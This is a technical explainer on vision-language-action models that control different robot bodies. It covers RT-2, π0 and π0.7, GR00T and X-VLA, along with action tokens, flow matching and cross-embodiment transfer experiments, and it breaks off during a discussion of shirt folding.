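# Vision-language-action models shared across many robot bodies

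## What a vision-language-action model is and what robots can share

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the name for a network that ran one type of mobile robot arm. Developers have since built single models that run table-top arms, two-armed stations and humanoids, and the defence company Scout AI sells one called Fury for ground vehicles and drones. A fault in such a network could in principle affect every kind of machine that runs it.

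Suppose someone asks a robot at a kitchen counter to put a paper cup in a bin. The robot needs a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. In a VLA, the network is the policy. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey of the field (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), writes a policy as π(*a* | *h*, *c*). This is the probability of choosing the movements *a*, given the history *h* of what the robot has observed and done so far and a context *c*, such as an instruction. For the cup, *h* includes the latest camera image, *c* is the sentence "put the cup in the bin", and *a* is the arm's next small movement or next several. After the robot moves, the camera takes a new image and the network runs again, a cycle that may repeat dozens of times before the cup is in the bin.

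The right movements depend on the robot's embodiment, or body: its joints, hands or grippers, sensors and control system. A two-fingered gripper pinches the cup by its rim, a five-fingered hand can close around it, and a humanoid has to keep its balance while it leans towards the bin. The same instruction in the same kitchen therefore requires different output numbers for each body, which is the main obstacle to sharing one network among them.

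VLAs typically learn by imitation. A person operates the robot by remote control, putting cups in bins many times, while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to what the operator did. In the notation of Mehta and colleagues, training maximises the average of log π(*a\** | *h*, *c*) over the recordings, where *a\** is the operator's movement. The formula has no term for whether the cup lands in the bin. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the network improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the outcome.

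Recordings of this kind are slow to make. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google collected the data behind RT-2 by building three test kitchens, buying 13 robots, and having workers guide the robots through tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months. That is still far less data than the billions of images and sentences on the web. Developers therefore start with a network that has already gone through pretraining, a long first round of training on plentiful general data. They usually choose a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The vision-language model that a developer turns into a VLA is called the VLA's backbone.

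Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a given robot or task. A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, so a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on data involving cups and bins gets a new checkpoint and can keep the old one. A base model is a trained robot model that others adapt to their own robots and tasks. It already outputs movements, whereas a backbone outputs only text.

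### RT-2

In an earlier Google system, a vision-language model called PaLM-E wrote short commands in English, such as an order to move a blue block to the left, and a second, smaller network turned each command into movements. Brohan and colleagues objected that in such designs the network that moves the arm does not benefit from what the larger model has learned from the web. They instead trained the vision-language model to output the movements itself, as if they were words.

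A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues divided each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 equal steps and used a token to represent each step. Each action was a string of eight whole numbers, such as "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". One number signals whether the task is over, three give the gripper's change in position from where it is now, three give its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. Each training example paired a camera image and a question, such as "What action should the robot take to put the cup in the bin?", with the correct string as the answer. The team also kept ordinary web pictures and captions in the training data so that the network would not lose what it had learned before. Robot recordings made up between half and two thirds of the data. After training, the same set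 of weights could answer questions about photographs and move an arm.

According to Google's *Speaking robot*, web data lets RT-2 identify trash without explicit training and gives it an idea of how to throw it away. The RT-2 paper is more careful, and reports that web data gave the robot no new motions. The robot recordings already contained plenty of examples of objects being put into receptacles. The web data added the ability to recognise an empty crisp packet or a used cup as trash.

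Brohan and colleagues tested this in about 6,000 trials. On more than 200 instructions like those in the recordings, two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time. RT-1, a far smaller predecessor with no vision-language backbone, succeeded 92% of the time, so the web knowledge did not help on familiar tasks. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 averaged 32%. The gap widened again on instructions that require knowledge absent from the robot recordings, such as moving a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The better version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials, the other version in 40% and RT-1 in 17%.

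Another comparison supports the view that pretraining caused the gain. A version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters (weights) averaged 9% success in unfamiliar conditions when it started without pretrained weights. The same network reached 42% when it started from the pretrained weights and trained on robot data. The figures are the developer's own, and the pretraining data for one of the two backbones included robot images that may resemble some of the test scenes, but no robot movements. The arm was still unreliable with web knowledge. The RT-2 versions built on the two backbones succeeded 35% and 33% of the time at an office desk cluttered with monitors, the hardest of the unfamiliar settings. RT-2 also did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, and grasping an object by its handle.

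All of these trials used one type of robot, a mobile arm. The team trained a separate 3-billion-parameter version on separate recordings for a second body, an arm that pushes objects around a table-top. RT-2 transferred knowledge from the web to a robot, but it remained to be shown whether one network could transfer a skill between robot bodies.

Newer models move robots faster and more smoothly. According to Understanding AI, the 5-billion-parameter RT-2 produced about five actions a second, whereas models from Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by former members of the RT-2 team, use a technique called flow matching to output an action chunk of up to 50 future movements at once. Developers have also begun to train one network on recordings from several robot bodies, and the tasks have grown from a single pick or push to jobs that last several minutes.

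### The planner and the VLA

A VLA is suited to instructions like "Put the cup in the bin" but not to goals like "Clear up after the party", which require someone or something to decide what to clear, in what order, and when the job is done. Developers commonly leave those decisions to a planner, a separate vision-language model that splits a goal into steps and passes them to the VLA. Google DeepMind calls its planner an embodied reasoning model.

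*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes this arrangement. The planner receives the user's request, looks up outside information if it needs to, for example through a web search, and lists the steps. It sends each step to the VLA as an ordinary sentence and judges from the camera images whether the step has succeeded before sending the next. At the party, the planner might send "pick up the paper cup", wait until the cup is in the gripper, and then send "put the cup in the bin". If the cup falls on the floor, the planner can send the first instruction again.

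The planner in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) accepts text, images, video and audio and outputs only text. The VLA in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) accepts text, images and sensor readings of the robot's own body, and outputs only numbers for movement. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can register a VLA with the planner as a tool, as they can other software such as a navigation program. They can therefore replace either the planner or the VLA without changing the other.

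One planner can also serve several bodies. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid called Apollo 2 that walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and places it in a green bin at the bottom. Parada also presents the planner as able to coordinate different types of robots on a single job. The humanoid and another robot might then have different VLAs but receive instructions from the same planner.

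In practice the two parts overlap. The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can write out intermediate steps as small as "move the gripper to the left" before the robot moves. Beneath the VLA is usually a third layer, the low-level controller. This conventional software on the robot turns target positions into motor commands and can enforce limits on speed and force. Google DeepMind recommends that users of its on-device VLA rely on such controllers for balance, force control and avoiding collisions.

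### Four levels of sharing

Two robots can "use the same model" in several senses, and these differ in how much the robots actually have in common. From the closest to the loosest, the levels are:

1. Same checkpoint. Both robots run identical weights. One checkpoint of *Gemini Robotics 1.5* controlled ALOHA (a two-armed station), a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid, with no extra training for any of them. The trade site Humanoid Guide, in *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, reports the same of the 2026 model: one checkpoint ran Apollo 2 with two makes of hand and a Franka Duo with a gripper.

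2. Same base model. Each robot runs its own checkpoint, but developers fine-tuned both checkpoints from one earlier robot model. Google DeepMind (2025) trained the first Gemini Robotics On-Device model only for ALOHA robots and then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and to Apollo, so that each body had separate weights. The 2026 version typically needs fewer than 200 examples for a new two-armed robot, according to Parada. The result is far from perfect: in Google DeepMind's tests the adapted model reached a success rate of about 76% on one new robot and 53% on another.

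3. Same backbone. The robots' control systems come from one vision-language model, but each had its own training for robot work. PaLM-E is the nearest early example. Google first used it as a planner above a smaller network and later made it the backbone of one version of RT-2, so a robot under the old arrangement and a robot under the new one had a vision-language model in common and no network that had learned to move an arm. The two parts of one robot's system can be related in the same way. The planner and the VLA in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) both derive from Gemini 2.0, which matters wherever a designer counts on the planner to catch the VLA's mistakes.

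4. Same training data only. The robots' models have no weights in common but learned from the same recordings. RT-1 and RT-2 stand in this relation. Brohan and colleagues trained both on the same robot demonstrations, yet RT-1 is a 35-million-parameter network with no vision-language backbone, and the largest RT-2 has 55 billion parameters and a backbone that read much of the web. Unrelated laboratories that train on a public collection such as Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from many kinds of robot, are in the same position.

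Identical robots have long run identical software, so the closest level of sharing is not new for them. RT-2 went further. Its network was too large for the robot's own computer, so it ran in a data centre, and several robots could send their images to the same service. The later models are new because one checkpoint runs bodies that do not resemble each other.

Two robots said to share a model may run the same checkpoint or only have checkpoints trained from the same base model, which affects how errors are corrected. A developer can correct a shared checkpoint once and send the same file to every machine. If the robots share only a base model, each owner has a separately trained copy, and correcting the original doesn't change the copies until someone trains them again. Whether the robots share a planner is a separate question, because two robots with unrelated VLAs may still call the same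 one over the internet.

### One question in two halves

A flaw in a shared model could affect every robot that runs it. Suppose a network mistakes white china cups for paper ones, and a kitchen arm drops somebody's mug in the bin. A humanoid in another building runs the same network, but it has different hands and sees the counter from a different height, so it may make the same mistake, a different one, or none. When several machines fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They fear it more than the same number of unrelated breakdowns because keeping a spare doesn't help if the spare has the same fault.

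Whether a shared model also spreads goals depends on what counts as a goal. In the everyday sense, a robot's goal comes from outside the VLA, from the user's instruction or the planner's next step, so two robots with one model can have entirely different jobs. In a stronger sense, a goal would be a lasting tendency in the weights themselves, such as a tendency to clear objects out of sight whatever the instruction. Robots that shared such a tendency could work towards the same end with quite different movements and without communicating. Finding the same error on two bodies is enough to show a shared flaw, but to show a shared goal, an observer would need to see robots keep pursuing one result across different bodies and instructions, and find another route when something blocks the first.

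## How one network moves different bodies

At each instant, a common industrial arm called the UR5e needs seven numbers, six for its joints and one for its gripper. A pair of arms on a wheeled base may need 17. A network that controls both has to accept and produce lists of different lengths, and each number has to correspond to the right part of the robot. Developers have several ways to do this, and some let the two robots share much more of the network than others do.

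Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters, is an example of how the parts work together. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used it to control one-armed and two-armed robots, some of them on wheels. All have two-fingered grippers, so they vary less than the arms and humanoids that share Google DeepMind's checkpoint.

### One control cycle

Suppose a two-armed robot running π0.7 has to put a paper cup in a bin. It has one camera facing forward and one on each wrist. The software resizes each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and can add up to six earlier ones from the same camera, taken one second apart. The model also receives the current position of every joint, measured by sensors in the arms. The remaining input is the prompt, which might read: "Task: clear the table. Subtask: put the cup in the bin. Speed: 2000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false. Control Mode: joint."

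A person or a planner supplies the subtask. Speed is the length of the whole job in steps, so 2,000 means 40 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. Each recording is labelled with its actual speed, quality and mistakes, so the developers can train on slow, clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. At run time they always set quality to 5, the top mark, and mistakes to false, and they choose a speed typical of the quicker recordings. The control mode, either "joint" or "ee" (end effector), determines whether the network outputs target positions for the joints or for the gripper. The prompt can also include up to three pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating network produces. The prompt has no field for the robot's name, so the network gets its information about the body mainly from the camera images and the joint positions.

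The backbone then encodes these inputs. In π0.7, the backbone is Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google. Gemma 3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It converts each piece of input, such as an image patch, a word or a set of joint positions, into a vector (a long list of numbers). A mechanism called attention then repeatedly updates each vector with information from other vectors. After these updates, the vectors for the words "the cup" can contain information about where the cup is in the picture.

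The action expert, a smaller transformer with 860 million parameters, uses these vectors to output an action chunk of 50 steps. Each step is a complete set of targets for the robot's joints and grippers. In its simplest form, with three cameras, the whole computation takes 38 milliseconds on one data-centre processor. Adding earlier pictures and images of the goal raises that to as much as 127 milliseconds.

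The chunk goes to the low-level controller, here a simple proportional-derivative controller that runs without the network. It pushes each joint with a force equal to one constant times the remaining distance to the target, minus another constant times the joint's speed, so the joint moves quickly when it is far from the target and settles without overshooting. Engineers choose the two constants to suit the arm's weight and motors. In "ee" mode, the software also uses inverse kinematics, again without the network, to calculate the joint positions that would put the gripper where the network specified.

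A chunk has the same number of steps on every robot, but each step lasts longer on the UR5e, which takes 20 steps a second (20 Hz), than on the other robots, which take 50. A robot executes only the first 15 or 25 steps of a chunk, then replaces the rest with a new chunk based on newer images.

| | Robots at 50 Hz | UR5e at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Full chunk of 50 steps | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
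| 25 steps | 0.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| 15 steps | 0.3 seconds | 0.75 seconds |

If someone moves the bin just after a chunk starts, a UR5e that executes 25 steps may keep reaching for the old spot for more than a second. Two robots with identical arms would also need different outputs for the same motion if their controllers ran at different rates. A gripper travelling at 10 centimetres a second moves 2 millimetres per step at 50 Hz and 5 millimetres at 20 Hz.

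The arm keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk of actions, so the start of that chunk is slightly out of date when it arrives. Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 12 steps (240 milliseconds at 50 Hz) during training so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the old one.

### Action tokens

RT-2 divided each dimension of a movement into 256 bins and output the movement as tokens. It needed no action expert or other new parts, because a language model already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

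Probabilities are useful because there is often more than one good movement. If a mug stands between the gripper and the paper cup, some operators will have gone round it to the left and others to the right. A network trained to output a single number as close as possible to the recordings would tend to average the two and hit the mug. If it outputs probabilities instead, it can put half on a bin to the left and half on a bin to the right, and then pick one.

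However, the bins limit precision. If a dimension spans 50 centimetres, each of the 256 bins covers about 2 millimetres. Speed is a more serious problem, because a language model produces tokens one after another. RT-2 needed eight tokens for a single movement. A 50-step chunk for a two-armed robot with 14 numbers per step contains 700 numbers, so at one token per number the network would have to run 700 times in a row.

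This weakness hurt performance in tests that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) reported in *π0*, a paper on an earlier Physical Intelligence model of the same name. They trained OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that predicts action tokens one movement at a time, on the same robot recordings as π0. On five tasks, including folding a shirt and clearing a table, π0 scored far higher, even in a version trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. Physical Intelligence ran the comparison itself, with only ten attempts per task. π0 also differs from OpenVLA in both outputting whole chunks of movements and generating them without tokens, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes.

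FAST, a later tokenizer by some of the same researchers, makes chunks practical for models that use tokens. It treats each dimension of the chunk as a curve over time, then keeps the broad shape and drops the finest detail, as JPEG does with a photograph. This shortens the string of tokens. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists results for π0 with both kinds of output on simulated tests. On the LIBERO tasks, the original π0 averaged 94% and the FAST version 86%. On two parts of the Simpler test, the FAST version was ahead by three to four percentage points. OpenVLA's disadvantage may therefore have come more from its lack of chunks than from its use of tokens.

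### Flow matching and the action expert

Flow matching produces a whole chunk at once and doesn't use bins. It starts with random numbers in every position of the chunk and adjusts all of them together, in a few passes, until they form a plausible movement. Training teaches the network which way to adjust them. Black and colleagues train π0 to minimise

L^τ(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(A^τ, o) − u(A^τ | A) ‖²

where, leaving out the subscripts for time:

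- A is the recorded action chunk, the 50 steps that the operator's robot actually took.
- o is the observation: the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions.
- ε, which enters through A^τ, is a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers from a bell curve.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of recording and noise.
- A^τ is the mixture itself, τA + (1 − τ)ε. At τ = 0 it is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recording.
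- v_θ is the network's output, and θ stands for its weights.
- u is the correct answer, the direction from the noise to the recording, A − ε.
- E is the average over recordings and random draws, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences.

Black and colleagues print u with the opposite sign, as ε − A. This must be a mistake, because their procedure for generating movements adds the network's output to the noise, and with the printed sign each addition would lead away from the recorded movement. Zheng and colleagues print the correct version, A − ε.

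Suppose the recording has one joint at 10 degrees at one step, and the random number is −2. With τ = 0.25, the network receives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, along with τ and the observation. The correct output is 10 − (−2) = 12, which the network has to produce without access to the recording. Over many examples, it can do so only by learning what people tend to do in scenes like the one in the images.

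At run time there is no recording, so the software starts with random numbers. It runs the action expert, adds a fraction of the output to the numbers, and repeats these two steps. π0 takes ten passes, so it adds a tenth of the output each time. If the joint's number starts at −2 and the network outputs 12 on every pass, the number rises by 1.2 each time and ends at 10. π0.7 needs five passes, and NVIDIA's humanoid model *GR00T N1* (2025) uses four for all its robots. Different random numbers can produce different movements, so one draw may send the gripper to the left of the mug and another to the right.

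Black and colleagues show the network noisy mixtures more often than nearly clean ones. They reason that a camera image and an instruction narrow down the right movement far more than a caption narrows down a picture, so the hard part is getting from noise to roughly the right movement. Flow matching still trains the network to imitate the operator. Ai and colleagues write the training goal as the log probability of the operator's movements, the quantity from the first section, and note that flow matching raises an approximate lower bound on it.

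In π0, the action expert is a second set of weights inside the same transformer. Words and pieces of images pass through the backbone's weights, which come from a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model called PaliGemma. Joint positions and the noisy chunk pass through the expert's 300 million weights, which are trained from scratch. The two sets are connected only through attention, which lets the expert use the backbone's vectors but not the reverse. The robot can therefore run the backbone once, store the result, and repeat only the small expert. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, π0 took 14 milliseconds to encode the images, 32 to process the observation, and 27 to run the expert ten times.

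π0.7 uses both ways of representing movement. During training the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens, while the expert learns by flow matching. The training procedure also stops the expert's errors from changing the backbone's weights, which Ai and colleagues say gives the backbone a more stable signal to learn from. When the robot runs, the expert alone produces the movements and the software leaves out the FAST tokens. The backbone has nevertheless learned to predict movements from thousands of recordings, so it is more than an image recogniser attached to the front of a motor system.

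### Bodies with different numbers of joints

The simplest way to fit several bodies into one network is padding. π0 uses a list of 18 numbers for every robot, enough for two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. A single UR5e uses seven places, a Franka arm eight and a pair of UR5e arms 14. The software fills the rest with zeros and masks the slots for cameras that a robot lacks. All the bodies then share every weight, including those in the layers that read the joint positions and output the movements. Like π0.7, π0 receives no label for the robot, so it must infer what each place in the list controls from its other inputs.

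When robots share all of a network's weights, those with the most recordings can dominate training. Black and colleagues counter this by weighting each combination of robot and task by its number of examples raised to the power 0.43, so a combination with 100 times as many examples gets about seven times the weight. Padding also can't accommodate a robot with more joints than the list has places. NVIDIA (2026) reports work with robot hands that have 22 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), more than π0's entire list can hold.

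Two robots that use the same place for the same joint can also differ in scale. Normalisation corrects for this by subtracting a robot's average from each number and dividing by the typical spread, both calculated from that robot's recordings. If one gripper usually moves 2 millimetres per step and another 5, both movements become roughly 1 after division. The software reverses the calculation before it sends the output to the robot. Normalisation adds a short table of constants for each robot but no robot-specific weights.

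Those constants are easy to overlook because they sit outside the network. An operator running NVIDIA's current model, GR00T N1.7, has to give an "embodiment tag" for the robot. According to *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained*, on the programming blog CodeForGeek, the tag selects the normalisation settings and the joint readings and actions that the model expects. With the wrong constants, a robot could turn a sensible output into a movement that is far too large, and testing on another body would not reveal the mistake.

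Another option, used by RT-2, is to describe movement by where the gripper goes rather than by what the joints do. Zheng and colleagues convert all their recordings to this form for X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters. They use three numbers for the gripper's position, six for its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. Three angles would be enough for the rotation, but angles jump from 359 degrees back to 0 after a full turn, and networks learn such jumps badly. During pretraining, each X-VLA chunk consists of 30 points spread over the next 4 seconds, so it covers the same length of time on fast and slow robots. With end-effector coordinates, all arms can share one output layer, and inverse kinematics, conventional software with no learned weights, handles the differences between them.

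Evidence that a common action format helps is mixed. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7*, a version for surgical robots, uses changes in end-effector position on seven robot platforms, with the stated aim of improving transfer between bodies. Zheng and colleagues found that pretraining a plain model on several robots lowered its success rate on a simulated WidowX arm from 40% to 25%. The rate rose to 50% after they put the actions into a common format, thinned out the steps and balanced the mix of data, but they made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the format helped. Ai and colleagues compared joint and end-effector control on models that preceded π0.7, in tasks for which the robot had no training data, and found no clear difference. They used joint control for their main transfer tests, including one in which π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms.

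A gripper's position also doesn't specify how a humanoid's fingers close, where its elbow goes or how its legs keep it upright. NVIDIA's GR00T models, which run humanoids as well as table-top arms, give each body its own input and output layers. In *GR00T N1*, one small network per body converts that body's joint positions and the noisy chunk into vectors of a standard length. A large transformer shared by all bodies carries out the flow matching, and another small network per body converts the result into movements for that body's motors. The vision-language backbone is also shared, and accounts for 1.34 billion of the 2.2 billion parameters.

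The newer GR00T models keep this design. In NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), a version that puts apples on a plate with a Unitree G1 humanoid, the input includes a whole number that identifies the body and selects its layers. The designers also pad the joint positions to a standard length before they enter the layer for that body. Two different robots can therefore run the same GR00T checkpoint but process their movements with different weights. Each robot's copy of the checkpoint also contains layers for other bodies, which that robot never uses.

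The model has no layers for a robot that was not in its training data, so the robot's owner has to train them. NVIDIA collected 402 demonstrations on the G1 for the apple task. According to *GR00T N1*, this training leaves the language part of the backbone unchanged and adjusts everything else, including the large transformer in the middle. Two owners who adapt the model to their own robots will therefore have the same language component, but the rest of their models will only be similar.

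Separate layers make it possible to add bodies that aren't robots. Videos of people contain no joint positions or motor commands, so NVIDIA trained another network to compare pairs of frames and assign a code to the motion between them. GR00T N1 treats those codes as the movements of one more body. The network assigned similar codes to a right arm moving left in eight different bodies, one of them human.

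Zheng and colleagues criticise separate output layers for taking effect only at the very end. Robot recordings also differ in camera position and choice of task, and an output layer can't adjust how the network reads the images. GR00T N1's separate input layers don't solve this either, because they handle joint positions and actions rather than images. X-VLA instead has a learned prompt for each data source, made of vectors rather than words, which enters the network with the other input at an early stage of producing the action. The vectors begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights until they steer the network towards movements that suit that source.

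The same paper compares four designs on recordings from seven hardware setups: separate output layers, separate input layers, written descriptions of the hardware, and learned prompts. Training was steadiest with learned prompts. Separate input layers tended to disturb what the backbone had learned from the web, and written descriptions needed careful wording for each setup. This comparison measured errors during training, not how well robots performed tasks. In a later test on the simulated WidowX arm, adding learned prompts to a model that already had other improvements raised success from 65% to 74%.

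X-VLA uses the same main transformer and vision-language encoder for all robots but has a separate prompt for each data source, so one type of robot can have more than one prompt. Two of the seven sources used the same Franka arm and differed only in which camera supplied the main view. After training, their prompts were so similar that they overlapped in a plot, while prompts for other hardware formed separate groups. A prompt trained on one robot, the UR5, also sped up early training on another, the WidowX, but the finished model performed worse than one with a prompt trained for the WidowX.

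For a new robot, Zheng and colleagues first train a new prompt while the rest of the network stays frozen, and then usually train everything together. They also tried training only 9 million parameters, about 1% of the total. With this method, they report success rates of 93% on LIBERO and 54% on the WidowX tasks, close to their figures for a fully fine-tuned π0. Models adapted this way share nearly all their weights, unlike copies of GR00T N1 fine-tuned in the usual way.

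### Where a shared error could arise

All these designs have a backbone that interprets the camera images and the instruction for every body. In π0.7, it makes up about four fifths of the network. If the backbone encodes a white china mug as a paper cup, the action expert or output layer receives the wrong information, whichever body it controls.

Whether errors in movement spread between robots depends more on the design. If GR00T's output layer for one humanoid has learned from recordings in which the operator squeezed too hard, that humanoid will crush paper cups, but a table-top arm running the same checkpoint has its own output layer and may handle them gently. In π0, all robots share the action expert and output layer, so an error learned from one robot's recordings could affect how another moves. Below the network, normalisation constants, inverse kinematics and controller settings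 differ from robot to robot in all the designs, so a mistake in them affects only the robots that use them.

Perception and task understanding are therefore mostly shared, while the last stage of motion is often specific to one body. But GR00T's large middle transformer also shapes movements for every body before the separate layers finish them, so a single error there could cause a weak grip on one robot and a misplaced hand on another. Testing a shared model on one robot checks only part of the common network, from one set of camera positions, and does not test another robot's output layer.

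## What carries over from one robot body to another

Running one checkpoint on two robots shows only that the network can produce movements for both. It may have learned to control each body separately, so that training on one doesn't help with the other. In that case, a flaw learned from one robot would not affect the other, because a flaw can spread only through something the network learned from one body and uses on another.

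Experiments test different degrees of transfer. Some add other robots' recordings to a robot's own and measure whether it gets better at tasks it already had recordings for. Others test zero-shot transfer, in which a robot attempts a task recorded only on a different body. For example, a table-top arm might have to put a paper cup in a bin when only a humanoid's recordings include bins. The network has still learned how the arm moves from recordings of it doing other tasks. A few experiments run the network on a robot that contributed no recordings.

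### Open X-Embodiment and CrossFormer

In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions, including Google DeepMind, pooled 60 existing datasets into Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on recordings from nine kinds of arm to make RT-1-X and RT-2-X. They described every arm's movements by the motion of its gripper but did not align the arms' coordinates, so two arms given the same numbers could move in different directions.

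Five academic laboratories compared RT-1-X with the methods they had developed for their own robot arms. Each laboratory had a fairly small dataset. On average, RT-1-X's success rate was 50% higher, in relative terms, than the local method's, and it did better in four of the five comparisons.

Training on pooled recordings from many robots made the small network worse on a robot that already had plenty of data. On Google's mobile arm, RT-1 succeeded in 92% of familiar tasks after training on that arm's recordings alone. RT-1-X, the same network trained on the pooled recordings, succeeded in 73%. The researchers concluded that a network of 35 million parameters was too small to learn from so many kinds of robot. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, scored 91% on the same tasks, so a larger network could learn from the other arms' recordings without getting much worse on this one.

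In another test of RT-2-X, researchers gave Google's mobile arm instructions for skills that were missing from its own recordings but present in Bridge, a dataset other laboratories had recorded on a small table-top arm, the WidowX. Several instructions depended on spatial relations, such as putting an apple on a cloth rather than near it. RT-2 succeeded 27% of the time and RT-2-X 76%. When the researchers retrained RT-2-X without Bridge, its success rate fell to 43%. The larger arm had therefore learned something from the WidowX recordings that the other arms' recordings could not fully replace.

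The benefit was also narrow. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2-X scored 61% and RT-2 scored 62%. The WidowX recordings helped the arm with the skills they contained but did not make it more capable in general. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested robots from outside the training data and could not yet predict when pooling would help.

All nine of those bodies were arms with a gripper at the end. In 2024 Doshi, Walke and colleagues tried a far wider range with CrossFormer, a transformer without a vision-language backbone. They trained it on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot. The same weights ran single arms, two-armed stations, wheeled robots, a four-legged robot and a quadcopter, with separate output layers for different classes of body. CrossFormer performed about as well as networks the team had trained for one body alone, so sharing a network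 across such different machines did not noticeably hurt performance. But Doshi and colleagues wrote that their results did not yet show significant positive transfer between bodies.

CrossFormer controlled an arm and a four-legged robot with the same weights, but neither gained much from the other's training data. This suggests that the model learned mostly separate skills for each body. It may matter that CrossFormer had no web knowledge for its bodies to share, whereas every body that runs a VLA uses the same backbone to recognise a cup. Even so, sharing weights is weak evidence that two robots will behave alike, particularly when they are as different as an arm and a drone.

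### Motion transfer in Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 1.5 on recordings of thousands of tasks from ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid, together with text, images and video from the internet. The company credits a method called motion transfer for the model's ability to use one robot's skills on another. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes motion transfer as a training recipe that, together with a new model architecture, gives the model a unified understanding of movements and their physical effects. The team also says that motion transfer aligns the different bodies and extracts what they have in common. It does not give a formula for the alignment or identify the layers that perform it, so another laboratory could not rebuild the method from this description.

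The experiments are easier to assess. For each robot, the team looked for tasks that appeared only in the recordings of another robot:

| Robot under test | Robots with recordings of the tasks | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Franka pair | 10 | Hang tape on a wall hook, unplug a USB cable |
| Franka pair | ALOHA and Apollo | 11 | Open a drawer by its knob, put socks in a bag |
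| Apollo | ALOHA | 7 | Push a door aside, wipe a pear with a towel |

Some of these tasks require movements that the robot under test had hardly ever made. ALOHA's recordings are nearly all of table-top work, with little reaching up or down, while the Franka arms' recordings include work with tools hung from an upright panel. Apollo's recordings contained nothing like opening a wardrobe. Other tasks require more familiar movements. The Franka pair had to put a stress ball, a beanie and a bag of sweets into a white bag, which is mostly picking things up and putting them down in a new setting. The team included such tasks to learn whether transfer also improves easier work.

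Models trained on one robot's recordings did poorly on these tasks. Gemini Robotics 1.5, which was trained on recordings from all three robots using motion transfer, did much better. To separate the effect of motion transfer from that of the extra data, the team also trained a version on all three robots' recordings without it. How much each contributed varied with how much data each robot had to begin with.

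ALOHA had the most recordings of its own, and adding the other robots' data made little difference to it until the team also used motion transfer. The Franka pair, with a moderate amount of data, gained from both. Apollo had the fewest recordings and gained the most from the added data, but motion transfer helped it less. The team suggests that its method may align bodies less well when they differ as much as a humanoid and a table-top arm.

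This ablation (a comparison in which researchers remove one component at a time) doesn't fully explain why motion transfer helps. Some of the benefit could come from better learning on any data, whichever robot supplied it. The team didn't train a version with motion transfer on recordings from a single robot, which would have shown how much.

The main measure is a progress score, which gives partial credit. When hanging tape on the wall, a robot earns 0.2 for grasping the tape, 0.8 once it moves towards the hook, and 0.9 for trying and failing to hang it, so it could average 0.9 without hanging anything. The team therefore also reports full success rates on the transfer tasks, and says that the robots did complete tasks rather than only start them. It ran the competing models in turn on the same robot in the same place, so differences in lighting or gripper wear should not favour one of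 them.

### Shirt folding with π0.7

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7's zero-shot transfer across increasingly different robot bodies. The easiest task was setting a table, which operators had recorded on several types of robot. π0.7 and two earlier models from Physical Intelligence all did this well on a two-armed station that had no recordings of the task.

For two harder tasks, putting a bag in a backpack and organising food containers, all the recordings came from a pair of UR5e arms, but the team ran the tasks on its much smaller two-armed station. The oldest model, π0.5, now did badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. For the next task, operators had recorded the small station putting a shirt in a bag, holding the bag open with one gripper and inserting the shirt with the other. A single UR5e then had to do the same task. This arm was taller and had a longer reach, so π0.7 used it to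 pick up the shirt and place it in the bag from above. The older models did much worse.

In the main test, a pair of UR5e arms folded towels and T-shirts, although Physical Intelligence had never recorded anyone folding laundry with these arms. Its folding data came mostly from the small two-armed stations, whose light arms stand along one edge of the table. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides of the table, and have differently shaped grippers. The company's operators found them harder to steer and less suited to precise grasps. Transfer would therefore be useful here, because a company could record folding on cheap, light arms and run the skill on industrial ones.

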